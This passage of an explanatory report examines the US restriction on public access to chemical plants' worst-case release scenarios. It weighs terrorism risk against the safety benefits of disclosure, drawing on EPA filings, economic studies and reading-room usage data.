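6.6 deaths a year × 0.1 = 0.66 lives saved a year

1,000 deaths ÷ 0.66 = about 1,500 years

One additional attack of that size every 1,500 years would kill as many people as disclosure would save. No one could detect or rule out such a small increase from the historical record. Counting the injuries and evacuations that disclosure might prevent would strengthen the case for posting, and assuming a deadlier attack would weaken it.

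Several commenters called both assessments fundamentally flawed because neither put numbers on the risk or the benefit. EPA and the Department of Justice replied that they had too little time and no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or a crime. The analyses were not yet public, so no one could directly measure the effect of publishing them. The agencies added that they did not need statistics to decide how to distribute the information.

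The first part of that reply is fair. The second is harder to accept, because the agencies had to choose a quota and decide which items could go online, and both choices depend on the size of the risk. They could have given a range, with the assumptions behind it, so readers could see which assumptions mattered most. Instead, they argued that Congress had not meant the public to evaluate the assessments, except on whether they adequately supported the rule, because judgments about national security belong largely to the President.

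The agencies also left out some risks that commenters raised, including industrial espionage and the theft of ingredients for illegal drugs. They said that the Act required them to assess only releases caused by criminals and that they had no time to assess anything else.

About 1,000 plants had released their own analyses by August 2000, and comparing attacks on those plants with attacks on the rest would be the closest thing to a test of disclosure. But if attackers succeeded somewhere in the country once in 30 years and chose plants at random, the 1,000 open plants would suffer one attack every 450 years on average. If openness doubled their risk, they would suffer one every 225 years. Going 25 years without an attack on any of them would therefore be almost no evidence about whether disclosure raised the risk. The comparison would also miss the effect that worried the Department most,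 because releasing analyses one plant at a time does not create a searchable national list.

### The record since 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened the Department's claim about motives. At a 2005 U.S. Senate hearing on whether chemical plants needed security legislation, one speaker recalled that terrorists had taken four of more than 5,000 airliners and used them to murder some 3,000 people. The hijackers had turned airliners into weapons, as the Department feared others would do with chemical plants. But their targets were among the best-known buildings in the world, so they did not need a database to find them.

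In October 2001, the Army surgeon general ranked attacks on chemical plants as a threat second only to widespread use of biological weapons, according to ISHN's trade-press report *Chemical plant attack would be devastating*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targets for Terrorists* cites a Department of Justice estimate that 7,000 of the 15,000 plants could each affect more than 1,000 people, and an EPA estimate that 123 could each affect more than a million.

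These figures estimate the harm an attack might do, not how likely one is. They also count everyone inside a circle, although a real cloud would reach only some of them. Still, the 123 figure became part of the public argument for better security. Congress and the public could see from it that the greatest danger lay with fewer than one plant in a hundred, but an attacker could not use it to find those plants because it named none of them.

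Even after 2001, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still judged the near-term risk of death and injury from terrorism at chemical plants to be low relative to accidents, because terrorists had attempted few attacks on plants in the United States (Schierow, 2004, *Chemical Plant Security*). *Chemical Facility Security* (Schierow, 2006) repeated the judgment. The speaker at the Senate hearing, however, cited the same service for the claim that domestic and international terrorists had tried many times in the 1990s to cause chemical releases. These claims can both be true if most of the attempts happened abroad. An estimate of the risk based on past attacks therefore depends on whether foreign ones count, and Schierow's low estimate for the United States rests on the domestic record.

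Deciding what counts as an attack can be difficult too. In 2013 an explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, killed 15 people and damaged 350 homes. Three years later the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had deliberately started the fire that led to the explosion. Even if the Bureau was right, the case does not support restricting the scenarios, because no worst-case scenario described the explosion. It came from ammonium nitrate, which is not on EPA's list of regulated chemicals.

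The argument returned in 2025, when EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced that he would revisit the agency's 2024 accident-prevention rule. Truthout's *EPA Poised to Roll Back Rule* quotes his claim that the rule ignored national security experts and left plants "more vulnerable to attack". Industry groups had complained especially about the Public Data Tool, an online map that EPA had published separately from the rule. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had pushed for more disclosure, replied that the tool contained no sensitive information and that the Department of Homeland Security had reviewed the rule without raising concerns about its disclosure requirements. Neither Zeldin nor Minovi pointed to an attack or plot that had used the information.

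EPA's 2026 proposal to cut back the 2024 rule would remove burdens on plants unless specific data show that those burdens have reduced accidents or would do so. The restriction on worst-case scenarios could not meet an equivalent test for attacks. The agencies that adopted it said in 2000 that such data would be difficult, if not impossible, to obtain, and they relied on expert judgment. It may be reasonable to accept judgment about attacks but ask for data on accidents, because only accidents happen often enough to count. But many of the accidents that matter most are also rare, and a regulator that demands data for only one side will tend to favour the other.

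### Secrecy and protection

EHS Today's *Proposed Rule on Off-Site Consequences Information Attacked by Public Interest Groups* reported that activists in 2000 accused the government of using security as an excuse to keep vital information from the public. A related objection applies even if the government was sincere. Restricting who can read the scenarios does not change a plant's fences, tanks or stock of chemicals, so an attacker who chose the plant some other way would endanger just as many people.

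Federal auditors found that efforts to protect the plants lagged well behind the restriction on the scenarios. In 2003, more than three years after the 1999 Act, Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the federal government had not comprehensively assessed how vulnerable the chemical industry was to terrorism, and that no agency tracked which plants had improved their security. EPA believed it could interpret the Clean Air Act to require security improvements but did not try, because it expected lawsuits and thought new legislation would work better. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, had told its members to study their security and correct weaknesses, using Department of Justice guidelines. But GAO noted in 2004 that neither the government nor any other outside body checked whether companies' voluntary assessments were adequate.

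The auditors' findings show that limiting access cost the government little and was in place within a year, while improving security meant new powers, inspections and expense for thousands of companies. They do not prove that the restriction caused the delay, since the government had no security programme for chemical plants before 1999 either, and the 1999 Act had ordered a study of their vulnerability.

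Congress finally gave the Department of Homeland Security authority over security at high-risk chemical plants in 2006, and the Department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards the following year. Plants that held listed chemicals above set amounts had to report them. The Department then decided which plants were high-risk, and those plants had to prepare and carry out security plans. Congress exempted public water systems, so the waterworks in the earlier examples would have had no duties under the programme, even though access to their worst-case scenarios would have been restricted.

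The programme also created its own category of protected information about plants' vulnerabilities. EPA (2019) added protections for this information to its rules on what plants must share with local emergency planners, and kept Part 1400 as a limit on public access to the plans.

Keeping less of a chemical on site reduces the harm from both accidents and attacks. If the waterworks changed to smaller cylinders, its worst-case circle would shrink, and it would appeal less to an attacker looking for the largest circle. If public pressure leads plants to make such changes, disclosure reduces the damage an attacker could do even as it makes plants easier to find. Under the Act, the Department of Justice had to assess how much posting would increase risk, and EPA had to assess how much it would reduce accidents, so neither agency was responsible for weighing this possible security benefit.

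The authority for the chemical-security programme expired on 28 July 2023, after Congress failed to renew it. The Department of Homeland Security could then no longer require high-risk plants to follow their security plans or inspect them to check that they did. Part 1400, which limits who can read the worst-case scenarios, has no expiry date and stayed in force.

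## Does telling the public about chemical hazards make plants safer?

Restricting the worst-case scenarios makes plants less safe only if publishing them would have prevented accidents. In its half of the work that President Clinton had divided, the *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000), EPA concluded that disclosure would probably significantly reduce the number and severity of accidental releases, though it could not say by how much.

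Later research supports part of that conclusion. There is good evidence that disclosure led water utilities to break fewer health rules, and weaker evidence that it led manufacturers to cut routine emissions. Nobody has shown that publishing worst-case scenarios prevents chemical accidents, and the 1999 Act makes that hard to test.

### What EPA could test in 2000

Plants had filed their plans only in mid-1999, and hardly anyone outside government could read the restricted sections, so EPA could not yet measure any effect. It looked instead at other programmes that gave the public similar information, mainly the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported emissions of the inventory's core chemicals fell by 43 per cent between 1988 and 1997. In its summary, EPA contrasts this with a 28 per cent rise in industrial production since 1988, but the body of its assessment gives that figure for 1991 to 1997,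 a shorter period than the one for emissions.

EPA accepted that some of the fall in reported emissions came from changes in how plants estimated them, and environmental groups sometimes argued that most of it did. Companies said the cuts were real, but that they had made them because they noticed how much saleable material they were wasting, not because of embarrassing headlines.

To see whether press coverage affected emissions, EPA searched newspapers and magazines and found seven companies that reporters had repeatedly named as the country's worst polluters. Their emissions fell by between 65 per cent (3M) and 95 per cent (Inland Steel) from 1990 to 1996, compared with 43 per cent for the inventory as a whole. EPA also matched each of nine plants that the press had singled out in their own states with an uncriticized plant in the same region and industry that emitted the same chemicals.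 Only the criticized plants cut their emissions afterwards.

EPA called this an informal assessment. One weakness is that reporters chose those companies because their emissions were unusually high, and unusually high figures tend to fall anyway. A company with a lot of waste also has more cheap ways to reduce it. The plant pairs help to rule out trends within an industry, but EPA said it matched plants by region, industry and chemicals, not by the quantity emitted.

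EPA then examined sudden releases, which are closer to the accidents that risk management plans describe. In Massachusetts, Connecticut, Virginia and New Jersey, reported releases of hazardous substances from fixed sites fell by 60 per cent from their peak in 1992. Manufacturers' sudden releases of inventory chemicals fell by about 68 per cent from their peak in 1990. Oil spills and transport releases, which right-to-know laws mostly do not cover, showed no trend in the same states. EPA inferred that plants under public scrutiny had improved more than businesses without it.

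Counting from the peak year exaggerates any fall, and EPA noted that oil and transport spills had declined nationally. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, also issued a standard for hazardous chemical processes in 1992 and required plants to meet most of it by 1994. That standard, rather than public disclosure, could have reduced releases at plants without affecting oil spills from ships and lorries.

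EPA doubted that regulation alone was enough. The OSHA standard applied, at least in part, to nearly all of the industries responsible for almost 80 per cent of the serious accidents in the plans, but the number of accidents in those industries stayed about level from 1994 to 1999. This also weakens the case for disclosure, because chemical manufacturers, refineries and paper mills reported to the public inventory throughout those years and still had serious accidents.

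The chapter that reviews this evidence concludes that the availability of information "correlates with" a substantial reduction in risk. That is a fair summary, but it is weaker than EPA's prediction at the front of the document.

### Who responded to the inventory?

Economists have studied the inventory much more carefully than EPA had time to. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that when the data were first released in June 1989, newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about a company's emissions the higher its figures were. Reporting companies also lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of the release, after adjusting for general market movements. The release probably caused this loss, since few other events would have pushed down the shares of polluting companies in particular that day.

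It is less certain that the fall in share prices led companies to cut emissions. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the figures were published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Their managers may have been responding to shareholders. But these companies may equally have had the plants with the most room for improvement, or their managers may have worried that regulators had read the same figures.

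Investor pressure cannot fully explain why plants improve. When EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the inventory, thousands of plants had to disclose emissions they had not reported before. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that the plants that improved fastest were smaller than average, close to their company's headquarters and owned by private firms, which have no public share price to protect. A manager who lives near the plant may care more about what the neighbours think. Investors' reactions also varied between polluting industries, according to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013).

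Newspapers may be part of the link between disclosure and safety. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, combined emissions data for 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 with the locations of newspapers and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. This fits Hamilton's result for 1989.

Doshi and colleagues also found that large firms cut their total emissions without significantly cutting the particularly harmful ones. If readers rank companies by pounds released, the cheapest way for a company to move down the list is to cut the chemical it releases most, regardless of toxicity. EPA warned that cutting emissions out of fear of bad press could divert money from more serious risks.

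Other regulation was changing at the same time, which complicates all these studies. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui linked inventory releases to detailed records for individual petroleum refineries and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the reductions but did not cause them on its own.

The market evidence also applies to only some of the plants that file worst-case scenarios. Chemical makers and refineries were about 13 per cent of these plants in 2000. A town waterworks has no shareholders, so falling share prices couldn't give it a reason to store less chlorine.

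### How much of the fall was real?

A plant reports a chemical to the inventory only if it makes, processes or uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 500 pounds to 480. The plant no longer has to report, so its releases in the database drop from 500 pounds to nothing, although its actual releases fell by only 20 pounds.

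*What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds. If the same share applied nationally, which nobody has established, the 43 per cent fall would shrink to about 26 per cent. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups by performance, ignoring the thresholds put them in the wrong group up to 45 per cent of the time, so lists of the worst polluters based on these reports were also doubtful.

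The reports that plants did file may have been wrong as well. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' figures with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show reductions to match the large drops that companies claimed. They also used Benford's law, a rule about first digits. In many large sets of natural figures, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

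P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 per cent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent start with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend to miss this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed a steadily declining pattern of this kind, but the plants' own reports did not, which suggests that the estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals were inaccurate.

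Reporting may have improved since. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same digit test around a major change in EPA's lead-reporting rules in 2001. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) covered 7,684 sites and reported that their releases fit the law, so widespread errors or manipulation were unlikely. But it tested each site's total releases of all chemicals, where false figures for one chemical could easily disappear, so its result does not contradict the finding on lead and nitric acid. The test also misses a plant whose estimates are all too low by the same proportion, because multiplying every figure by a constant leaves a Benford pattern intact.

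House prices provide another check, because buyers who know and believe that an area is cleaner should pay more to live there. Economists who compared prices with inventory reports found that even large declines in reported releases raised prices by no more than half a per cent. They doubted the public could make sense of complicated emissions data. It is also possible that buyers understood the data and that the air had improved less than the reports implied. Either way, the small effect on prices makes it less likely that ordinary residents were the main source of pressure on the plants.

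### Drinking-water notices

Water utilities offer a cleaner test because independent rules define a violation and Congress treated utilities differently by size. In 1993, drinking water contaminated with the parasite cryptosporidium sickened about 400,000 people in Milwaukee and killed more than 50, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Drinking Water Contaminant Report*. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring community water systems to give customers an annual report listing any violations of the drinking-water standards. The first reports covered 1998.

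How a utility had to deliver the report depended on how many people it served. Utilities serving up to 500 people could provide a copy on request. Those serving 501 to 9,999 had to publish the report, for example in a local newspaper. Those serving 10,000 or more had to mail it to customers, and those serving 100,000 or more also had to post it online. Water quality does not change abruptly at these population thresholds, so researchers could compare utilities on either side of each one before and after the rule.

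*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, then extended the work to the whole country, using 1990 to 2001 data from more than 46,000 water systems. They counted health-based violations, in which a contaminant exceeded its legal limit or the utility failed to use a required treatment. They matched systems with similar characteristics and past violations, then compared how their records changed. Disclosure reduced violations by about 33 per cent, and the reduction lasted for at least the four years they could observe.

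Utilities could have made their records look better by adding more disinfectant, which kills the microbes that customers worry about but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no sign that utilities had traded one kind of violation for the other.

Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76 per cent of health-based violations to EPA, so the study's data are incomplete. Earlier research had also found utilities sampling their water strategically to avoid detecting violations, and checking for this nationally would have required going through every system's paper files. The study is therefore stronger evidence about recorded violations than about the water itself. Even so, its comparison with similar utilities, before and after the change, is much better evidence than any available for the inventory or the chemical plants.

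Baker and colleagues' most useful result for the reading rooms concerns why utilities improved. They thought the most likely explanation was that compiling the report taught utilities something about their own operations, although they had no data to test this directly. Lost sales were an unlikely motive, because customers could not easily switch supplier and drinking water is only a few per cent of what utilities sell. Political pressure should have been stronger in some communities than in others, but the response did not vary with customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues also found that whether utilities disclosed mattered more than how they did it. The extra effects of mailing and online posting were less robust nationally than the Massachusetts study had implied.

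If chemical plants also become safer because owners learn from preparing the information, the 1999 restriction may have had little effect on safety, since every owner still has to calculate how far a release would reach and put the answer in a plan. If the benefit comes from neighbours and reporters seeing the figures, most of it disappears when the figures stay in a federal building. The water studies support the first explanation, but a utility's annual water report covers rules it has actually broken. A plant's worst-case scenario describes an event that hasn't happened, and plants generally recalculate it only every five years.

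### Why accidents may respond differently

A manager who wants to reduce routine emissions can measure them, change something and see the new figure the following year. The effort may also pay for itself, since escaping chemicals are often wasted product. Accident prevention gives much less feedback because accidents are rare. In the five years before the first plans, about 7 per cent of plants (1,086 of about 15,000) reported one. A typical plant that halved its risk would most likely have no accidents to report either before or after the change.

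EPA pointed out that accidents are also harder to prevent because serious ones often follow a series of human and equipment failures. A company can't prevent them just by finding the largest number on a form and reducing it.

The worst-case distance, however, is more like an emissions figure, because it is steady and an owner can deliberately lower it by using a smaller vessel or a different chemical. Publishing it might therefore lead plants to reduce the harm an accident could do, even if it had no effect on how often accidents happen.

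The plants most likely to have accidents may not be the ones with the largest worst-case circles. Between 2004 and 2013, 1,008 plants had 1,517 reportable accidents, and 224 of those plants, under 2 per cent of all plants in the programme, had nearly half of the accidents. A resident looking for a badly run plant would learn more from the accident histories, which the 1999 Act never restricted, than from the circles.

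Accidents also often hurt people other than those the scenarios inform. All 33 deaths that plants reported in their first accident histories were on site. EPA identified an ammonia leak at an ice plant in Davie, Florida, in January 2000 as the first known case in the United States in which exposure to a released toxic chemical contributed to a death off site, that of a 70-year-old neighbour with heart disease and emphysema. Accidents affected neighbours in other ways, mainly by forcing them to evacuate or shelter indoors. But workers have the greatest stake in preventing ordinary accidents, and they can know that the plant is dangerous without seeing the scenarios.

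The most serious outcomes are difficult to study because they are rare. If disclosure prevented a tenth of 33 deaths over five years, it would save three or four people, but chance alone could easily move the total by six in either direction. Accidents of all kinds are common enough to count, but counting them does not explain why their number rises or falls.

### The accident record under the programme

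Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues had the best data on this question for *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (2007). The team, from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, worked with EPA and had access to the full plans. They compared the first wave of filings, in 1999 and 2000, with the second, in 2004 and 2005, which together covered about ten years of accidents.

The researchers followed 10,446 plants that filed both times. Their accident rate fell significantly, mainly because fewer accidents injured employees or contractors. Accidents with effects beyond the site did not decrease, and the severity of accidents changed little. Over the same period the plants became more hazardous by one measure, holding larger stocks of listed chemicals relative to the reporting thresholds, although their worst-case distances changed little.

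Pressure from neighbours should have produced roughly the opposite pattern, with the greatest improvement in accidents that affected neighbours. But this is a poor test of the effect of publicity, because the consequence analyses were available only on paper for most of the period. Kleindorfer and colleagues left the goal of informing the public out of their study because the government had cut back on it for security reasons.

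They suggested the programme itself as one possible reason for the drop in injuries. Its rules on training, maintenance and hazard reviews could well have protected workers. But every covered plant had to comply at about the same time, so there was no similar group outside the programme to compare them with. A fall in accidents also would not show whether inspections, paperwork or public scrutiny had caused it. Related work by the same group, including *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, which used accidents from 1995 to 1999, also reported statistical associations between plants' characteristics and their accidents.

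A researcher could in principle separate these causes by comparing accident rates at the roughly 1,000 plants that chose to publish their own analyses with rates at the rest. Accidents, unlike terrorist attacks, are frequent enough for this comparison to be useful, since 1,000 plants would have about 25 a year at the average rate. But the plants that volunteered their worst-case scenarios probably had good safety records already, so a lower accident rate among them would not show that disclosure made them safer.

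### Plants that cut their hazards

Some owners got rid of the hazardous chemical. The number of plants filing plans fell by about a fifth, from 15,145 in the first wave to 12,065 in the second. Kleindorfer and colleagues attributed this largely to owners who reduced their stocks, or diluted a chemical, until they were below the filing threshold. Others switched to something safer, such as water and sewage works that replaced chlorine gas with other disinfectants.

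Not all of the drop was an improvement. Some plants that should have filed probably didn't, and companies differed in how they calculated the quantity on site. A plant whose quantity falls from just above the threshold to just below it also leaves the programme without becoming much safer. Bennear found the same problem in the inventory. The Wharton team cautiously concluded that a shorter list of plants does not prove that the industry is less hazardous.

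Even where the change was real, the owner may have wanted only to avoid the cost of compliance, not publicity. EPA had evidence on this from Delaware, Nevada and New Jersey, which had each run accident-prevention programmes since the late 1980s or early 1990s. Hardly anyone ever asked to see the plants' reports. In New Jersey, fewer than ten individuals or organizations had requested any since 1988. Yet more than two-thirds of the plants that originally registered there switched chemicals or reduced their stocks to escape the programme. Its annual fees of $10,000 to $100,000 seem enough to explain those changes.

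In Delaware and Nevada, some plants that already complied with state law switched chemicals or cut their stocks when the federal programme began. Federal and state duties were similar, so these plants had already paid most of the cost of complying. EPA concluded that the owners wanted to avoid filing a plan that the public could read. This is the strongest evidence that disclosure itself reduced accident hazards, because the prospect of publicity was the main change. But owners may also have wanted to avoid a second set of forms or a second regulator that could fine them. EPA did not report how many plants were involved, so the size of the effect is unknown.

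Two other cases involved actual worst-case scenarios. In 1994 companies in West Virginia's Kanawha Valley worked out their scenarios with local emergency planners and explained them at booths in a shopping centre. Residents formed groups that pressed the companies to discuss using less toxic substances, and some worked with industry officials on a kit for sheltering indoors during a release. More people took an interest than in the formal meetings that the 1999 Act required, perhaps because the companies had chosen a place where people already went on a Saturday. EPA did not report whether any plant became safer as a result.

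The other case was the Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, DC. In late 1999 the *Washington Post* ran a series about the plant's chlorine and sulphur dioxide and apparent faults in its safeguards, using scenario information that the plant had voluntarily put in its plan's executive summary. The water authority and the mayor immediately promised to fix the problems. The authority improved security and brought forward its replacement of chlorine by a year and a half. It had already planned to stop using chlorine, so the publicity seems to have changed only the date, but removing large tanks of chlorine from the capital that much sooner was still a considerable benefit. The story depended on telling readers both how far the gas might spread and why they should doubt the plant's precautions.

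These cases show that published scenarios can work under favourable conditions, with an active newspaper or an industry willing to set up booths. They are weak evidence about the ordinary plant, whose scenario would have been one of 15,000 on a government website. EPA's figures show how much presentation matters. Scorecard, a site run by the advocacy group Environmental Defense, ranked plants and explained the health effects of their emissions. It had about 600,000 page views a month, while a plainer site with the raw inventory data had about 240,000 searches in a year. Page views and searches are different measures, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

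### Telling the firefighters and telling the town

Public pressure takes months or years to change a plant, but a fire crew has minutes to decide what to do. In 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killing 15 people. Twelve of them were emergency responders who had gone to fight the fire.

The responders needed to know what was burning, where the company kept it and whether to pull back. A company can give the fire department that information directly, through a site visit and a plan for each building, without making it public or helping an attacker. The 1986 right-to-know law already requires plants to send fire departments an annual inventory of their hazardous chemicals, and EPA found that local planners and responders did use such reports, for example during the Midwest floods of 1993. But a volunteer firefighter won't learn from a form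 listing a chemical and its quantity that a burning warehouse may explode. Someone has to read the form beforehand and train the crew.

Residents of West needed different information, and they needed it much earlier. The blast badly damaged a nearby nursing home, school and apartment building. People who had known about the hazard could have objected to building there, asked the company to store its fertilizer differently, or moved. The 1999 Act did not prevent them from learning about it, because anyone could ask for the inventory forms. But in 2000, EPA found that the average local emergency planning committee was receiving one request a year.

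Publishing every worst-case scenario would not have helped either group, because the scenarios do not cover ammonium nitrate.

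## Who uses the reading rooms, and did the restriction hold?

Hardly anyone reads the worst-case scenarios in the federal reading rooms provided for by the 1999 Act. According to EPA's 2025 filing under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the rooms had 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year. With 55 rooms, that averages about one visit per room every four and a half years.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate, about every three years, how much time their information requirements take up. Some figures in EPA's filings are counts, and others are assumptions that EPA has carried over from earlier filings.

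### What EPA counted and what it assumed

The count of 36 visits is probably incomplete. One passage of the 2025 filing attributes them to EPA's headquarters room, and another to headquarters and the regional rooms together. Neither mentions the rooms that the Department of Justice runs. For the previous filing, *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, EPA asked its own offices by email and got answers from headquarters and seven of its ten regions. Staff in Region 7, which covers four Midwestern states, did not know how many people had used the other federal rooms in their area.

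State and local agencies may also show people the analyses. For an earlier filing, EPA asked several of them how many visitors they had received, and none had recorded any. EPA did not repeat the inquiries for its 2025 filing, which counts 17 visits a year. Five of those are visits to state and local agencies that EPA assumed "to err on the conservative side".

The figure of 322 inquiries a year to the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, the online address check, is also an assumption. It is the average of 349 inquiries in 2019 and 295 in 2020. EPA left out 2021, when it received only 76, because the service was down for two months. But a two-month outage should reduce a year's total by only about a sixth, and the total fell by about three-quarters, so use of the service may have dropped. The 2025 filing uses 322 again without a new count.

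EPA's estimates of what the system costs the federal government are small:

| Federal work | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging and supervising 12 visits | 24 | $1,427 |
| Training staff at 55 rooms | 55 | $3,269 |
| Answering address inquiries | 161 | $16,502 |
| Handling requests for the restricted data | 38 | $3,895 |
| Total | 278 | $25,093 |

Including $35 for paper, the reading rooms account for about $4,700 of this, or roughly $390 a visit. Most of the money pays for an hour of security training for someone at each room, whether or not anyone visits.

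EPA's estimates of two staff hours and one visitor hour per visit look too low. Headquarters staff said each visit took them four to five hours, including half an hour of shredding, and that visitors usually read for two to three hours. In Region 1, which covers New England, visitors stayed four to five hours. EPA values an hour of the public's time at $44.40, so a five-hour visit costs the reader $222 before travel.

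However, EPA assumes that checking an address online takes an hour. That assumption accounts for 95 per cent of the filing's $15,052 estimate of the annual cost to the public.

### Visits since the early 2000s

EPA's earlier filings give a rough series.

| Years | Visits to federal rooms | Address inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No count given | 1,245 |
| 2013–2015 | 227 | About 260 a year |
| 2016–2018 | 76 | No count given |
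| 2019–2021 | About 30 | 720 in total |
| 2022–2024 | 36 | No new count |

The pandemic reduced visits in 2020 and 2021, but most of the decline came earlier. The figure of 30 may be slightly low, since the staff replies for those years add up to at least 37.

Use was probably higher in the early years, but EPA's filings don't show by how much. In its 2006 filing, EPA expected about 1,720 people to visit the federal rooms "in the next three years", but its calculations treated that number as an annual figure. Even the lower estimate, about 570 a year, is nearly 50 times the present rate.

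That was a forecast, and EPA's forecasts have run high. In 2016 EPA expected 300 federal visits a year, based on the rooms' reports for the previous three years. According to the 2022 filing, there were 227 visits in total over those three years, so someone may have mistaken a three-year total for an annual one. The rooms received 76 visits over the next three years, compared with the 900 that EPA's forecast implied.

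Address inquiries peaked in 2004, when many plants were submitting new plans. Local news coverage may have prompted some of the inquiries, but the service was also newer then, and EPA did not ask people why they used it.

### Who comes

EPA does not publish visitors' occupations or reasons for coming, but the number of plants they ask about gives some idea of who they are. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the headquarters room in Washington had 23 visits and requests for 212 plants, or about nine plants a visit, close to the monthly limit of ten. Regional rooms had a different kind of reader. Region 9 reported one plant per person, Region 4's only visitor asked for three, and Region 8 staff said people were usually interested in a particular plant.

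The headquarters visitors were probably mostly people working on chemical safety or security, such as campaigners, lawyers, consultants or journalists. A resident worried about the local waterworks would have little reason to ask for the plans of nine plants. If so, the ordinary neighbours Congress had in mind when it made the plans public account for only a handful of visits a year nationwide.

The EPA reading room in Region 6, which includes Texas and Louisiana, had no visits in three years, although few parts of the United States have more large chemical plants.

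Officials use the restricted data much more than the public does. Between 2019 and 2021, EPA mailed 330 discs of it under 19 standing requests and set up 62 accounts for state and local bodies to download it. From 2022 to 2024, EPA recorded 114 registrations for online access, three times the number of public visits, though not all the registrations came from state and local agencies.

Local emergency planning committees have requested very few of the worst-case analyses. When the rule came out, EPA expected 1,500 active committees to request them. By 2006 it had received about ten requests in three years, and in each year from 2019 to 2021 only three of the country's roughly 3,000 committees registered. Committees were supposed to give residents easy access to the analyses, but they can't do that without obtaining them first. Staff in EPA's Region 7 said that no state or local reading rooms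 existed there.

### The website that EPA credits

EPA attributes the low numbers to the plans now being available online. The 2025 filing says visits have "declined significantly" because a Right to Know website makes the data public, and that the site was expected to make reading-room visits largely unnecessary.

The site is the Right-to-Know Network, which an advocacy group and later a newspaper kept running. It went online in 1989 to give reporters access to the Toxics Release Inventory, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *RTK Net Reporting Tools Still Sharp After Many Years* (2012). It later became part of OMB Watch, a group that monitored the federal government.

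OMB Watch had to sue EPA to get the risk management plans, even without the restricted sections. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that EPA refused to release them on the ground that they were internal agency rules. OMB Watch appealed, waited two years without an answer and then sued. Thirty days later, EPA released the plans without explanation, and they went into the network's searchable database.

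OMB Watch became the Center for Effective Government, which closed in 2016, and the *Houston Chronicle* took over its site, RTK NET. That November, one of the newspaper's programmers announced in a blog post, *RTK NET is back up* (2016), that the site was working again, "sort of", through a page of links he had put together in two minutes. The newspaper did not have the time or money to rebuild the site alone. The Reynolds Journalism Institute and journalism students at the University of Missouri produced a new version, according to the institute's *Houston Chronicle, RJI partner to keep chemical company data site available*.

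EPA now cites the Right-to-Know Network's *Risk Management Plans (RMP)* page, which has data that EPA compiled on 30 April 2018. The page is hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its address appears to include a course number and the autumn 2018 term, so it may be a student version rather than the site the newspaper launched. It offers accident histories, quantities of chemicals on site, and lists of plants and accidents by state.

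The site does not offer the offsite consequence analyses. When the *Chronicle* rescued the database, SEJ pointed out that these were missing because the law restricts them. The institute's article may have given a different impression, because it lists worst-case scenarios and vulnerable zones among a plan's contents, but it was describing the plans, not the site.

EPA's explanation therefore has a serious gap, because the site omits how far the waterworks' chlorine could travel and how many people live inside the circle. Its data are also old. Plants must resubmit their plans at least every five years, so nearly every plan in a 2018 collection was due for replacement by 2025.

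The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the site replaced visits. The network already had the plans by 2012, yet the rooms had 227 visits in the three years from 2013. Visits fell most steeply between 2016 and 2018, when the site lost its owner and was partly out of service. The site may still have replaced some visits, because the rooms also provide the unrestricted parts of the plans on request, and a person who wanted only a plant's accident history could read it online. That can explain part of the decline, but not why so few people want the restricted part.

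### Other reasons for low use

The rooms have become less convenient. About 15 of them accepted visitors without an appointment in 2006, and now only the one at headquarters does. The Department of Justice asks for at least seven days' notice. Visits are also long and take place in federal offices during working hours, often in another city. Any of this could put off someone with a mild interest in a nearby plant.

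But inconvenience cannot be the whole explanation for the low use. The address check is online and requires no appointment, yet it drew only a few hundred inquiries a year. New Jersey's programme and local committees also received few requests, even though no federal rule restricted access there. Very few Americans have ever gone to an office to ask for a document about chemical hazards.

People may still want the information. Scorecard's rankings, which named the plants, drew many readers. The address check does not name them, and an answer of "might" or "might not" gives people little reason to come back or to tell their neighbours.

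Ignorance of the rooms probably matters a great deal, though no survey has measured it. The most suggestive evidence is that EPA invited public comments on its 2006, 2016, 2022 and 2025 filings and received none. Even the public interest groups that had attacked the draft reading-room rule in 2000 did not write in to object to the quota or the appointments. Perhaps they had given up, or perhaps they missed the paperwork notices in the *Federal Register*.

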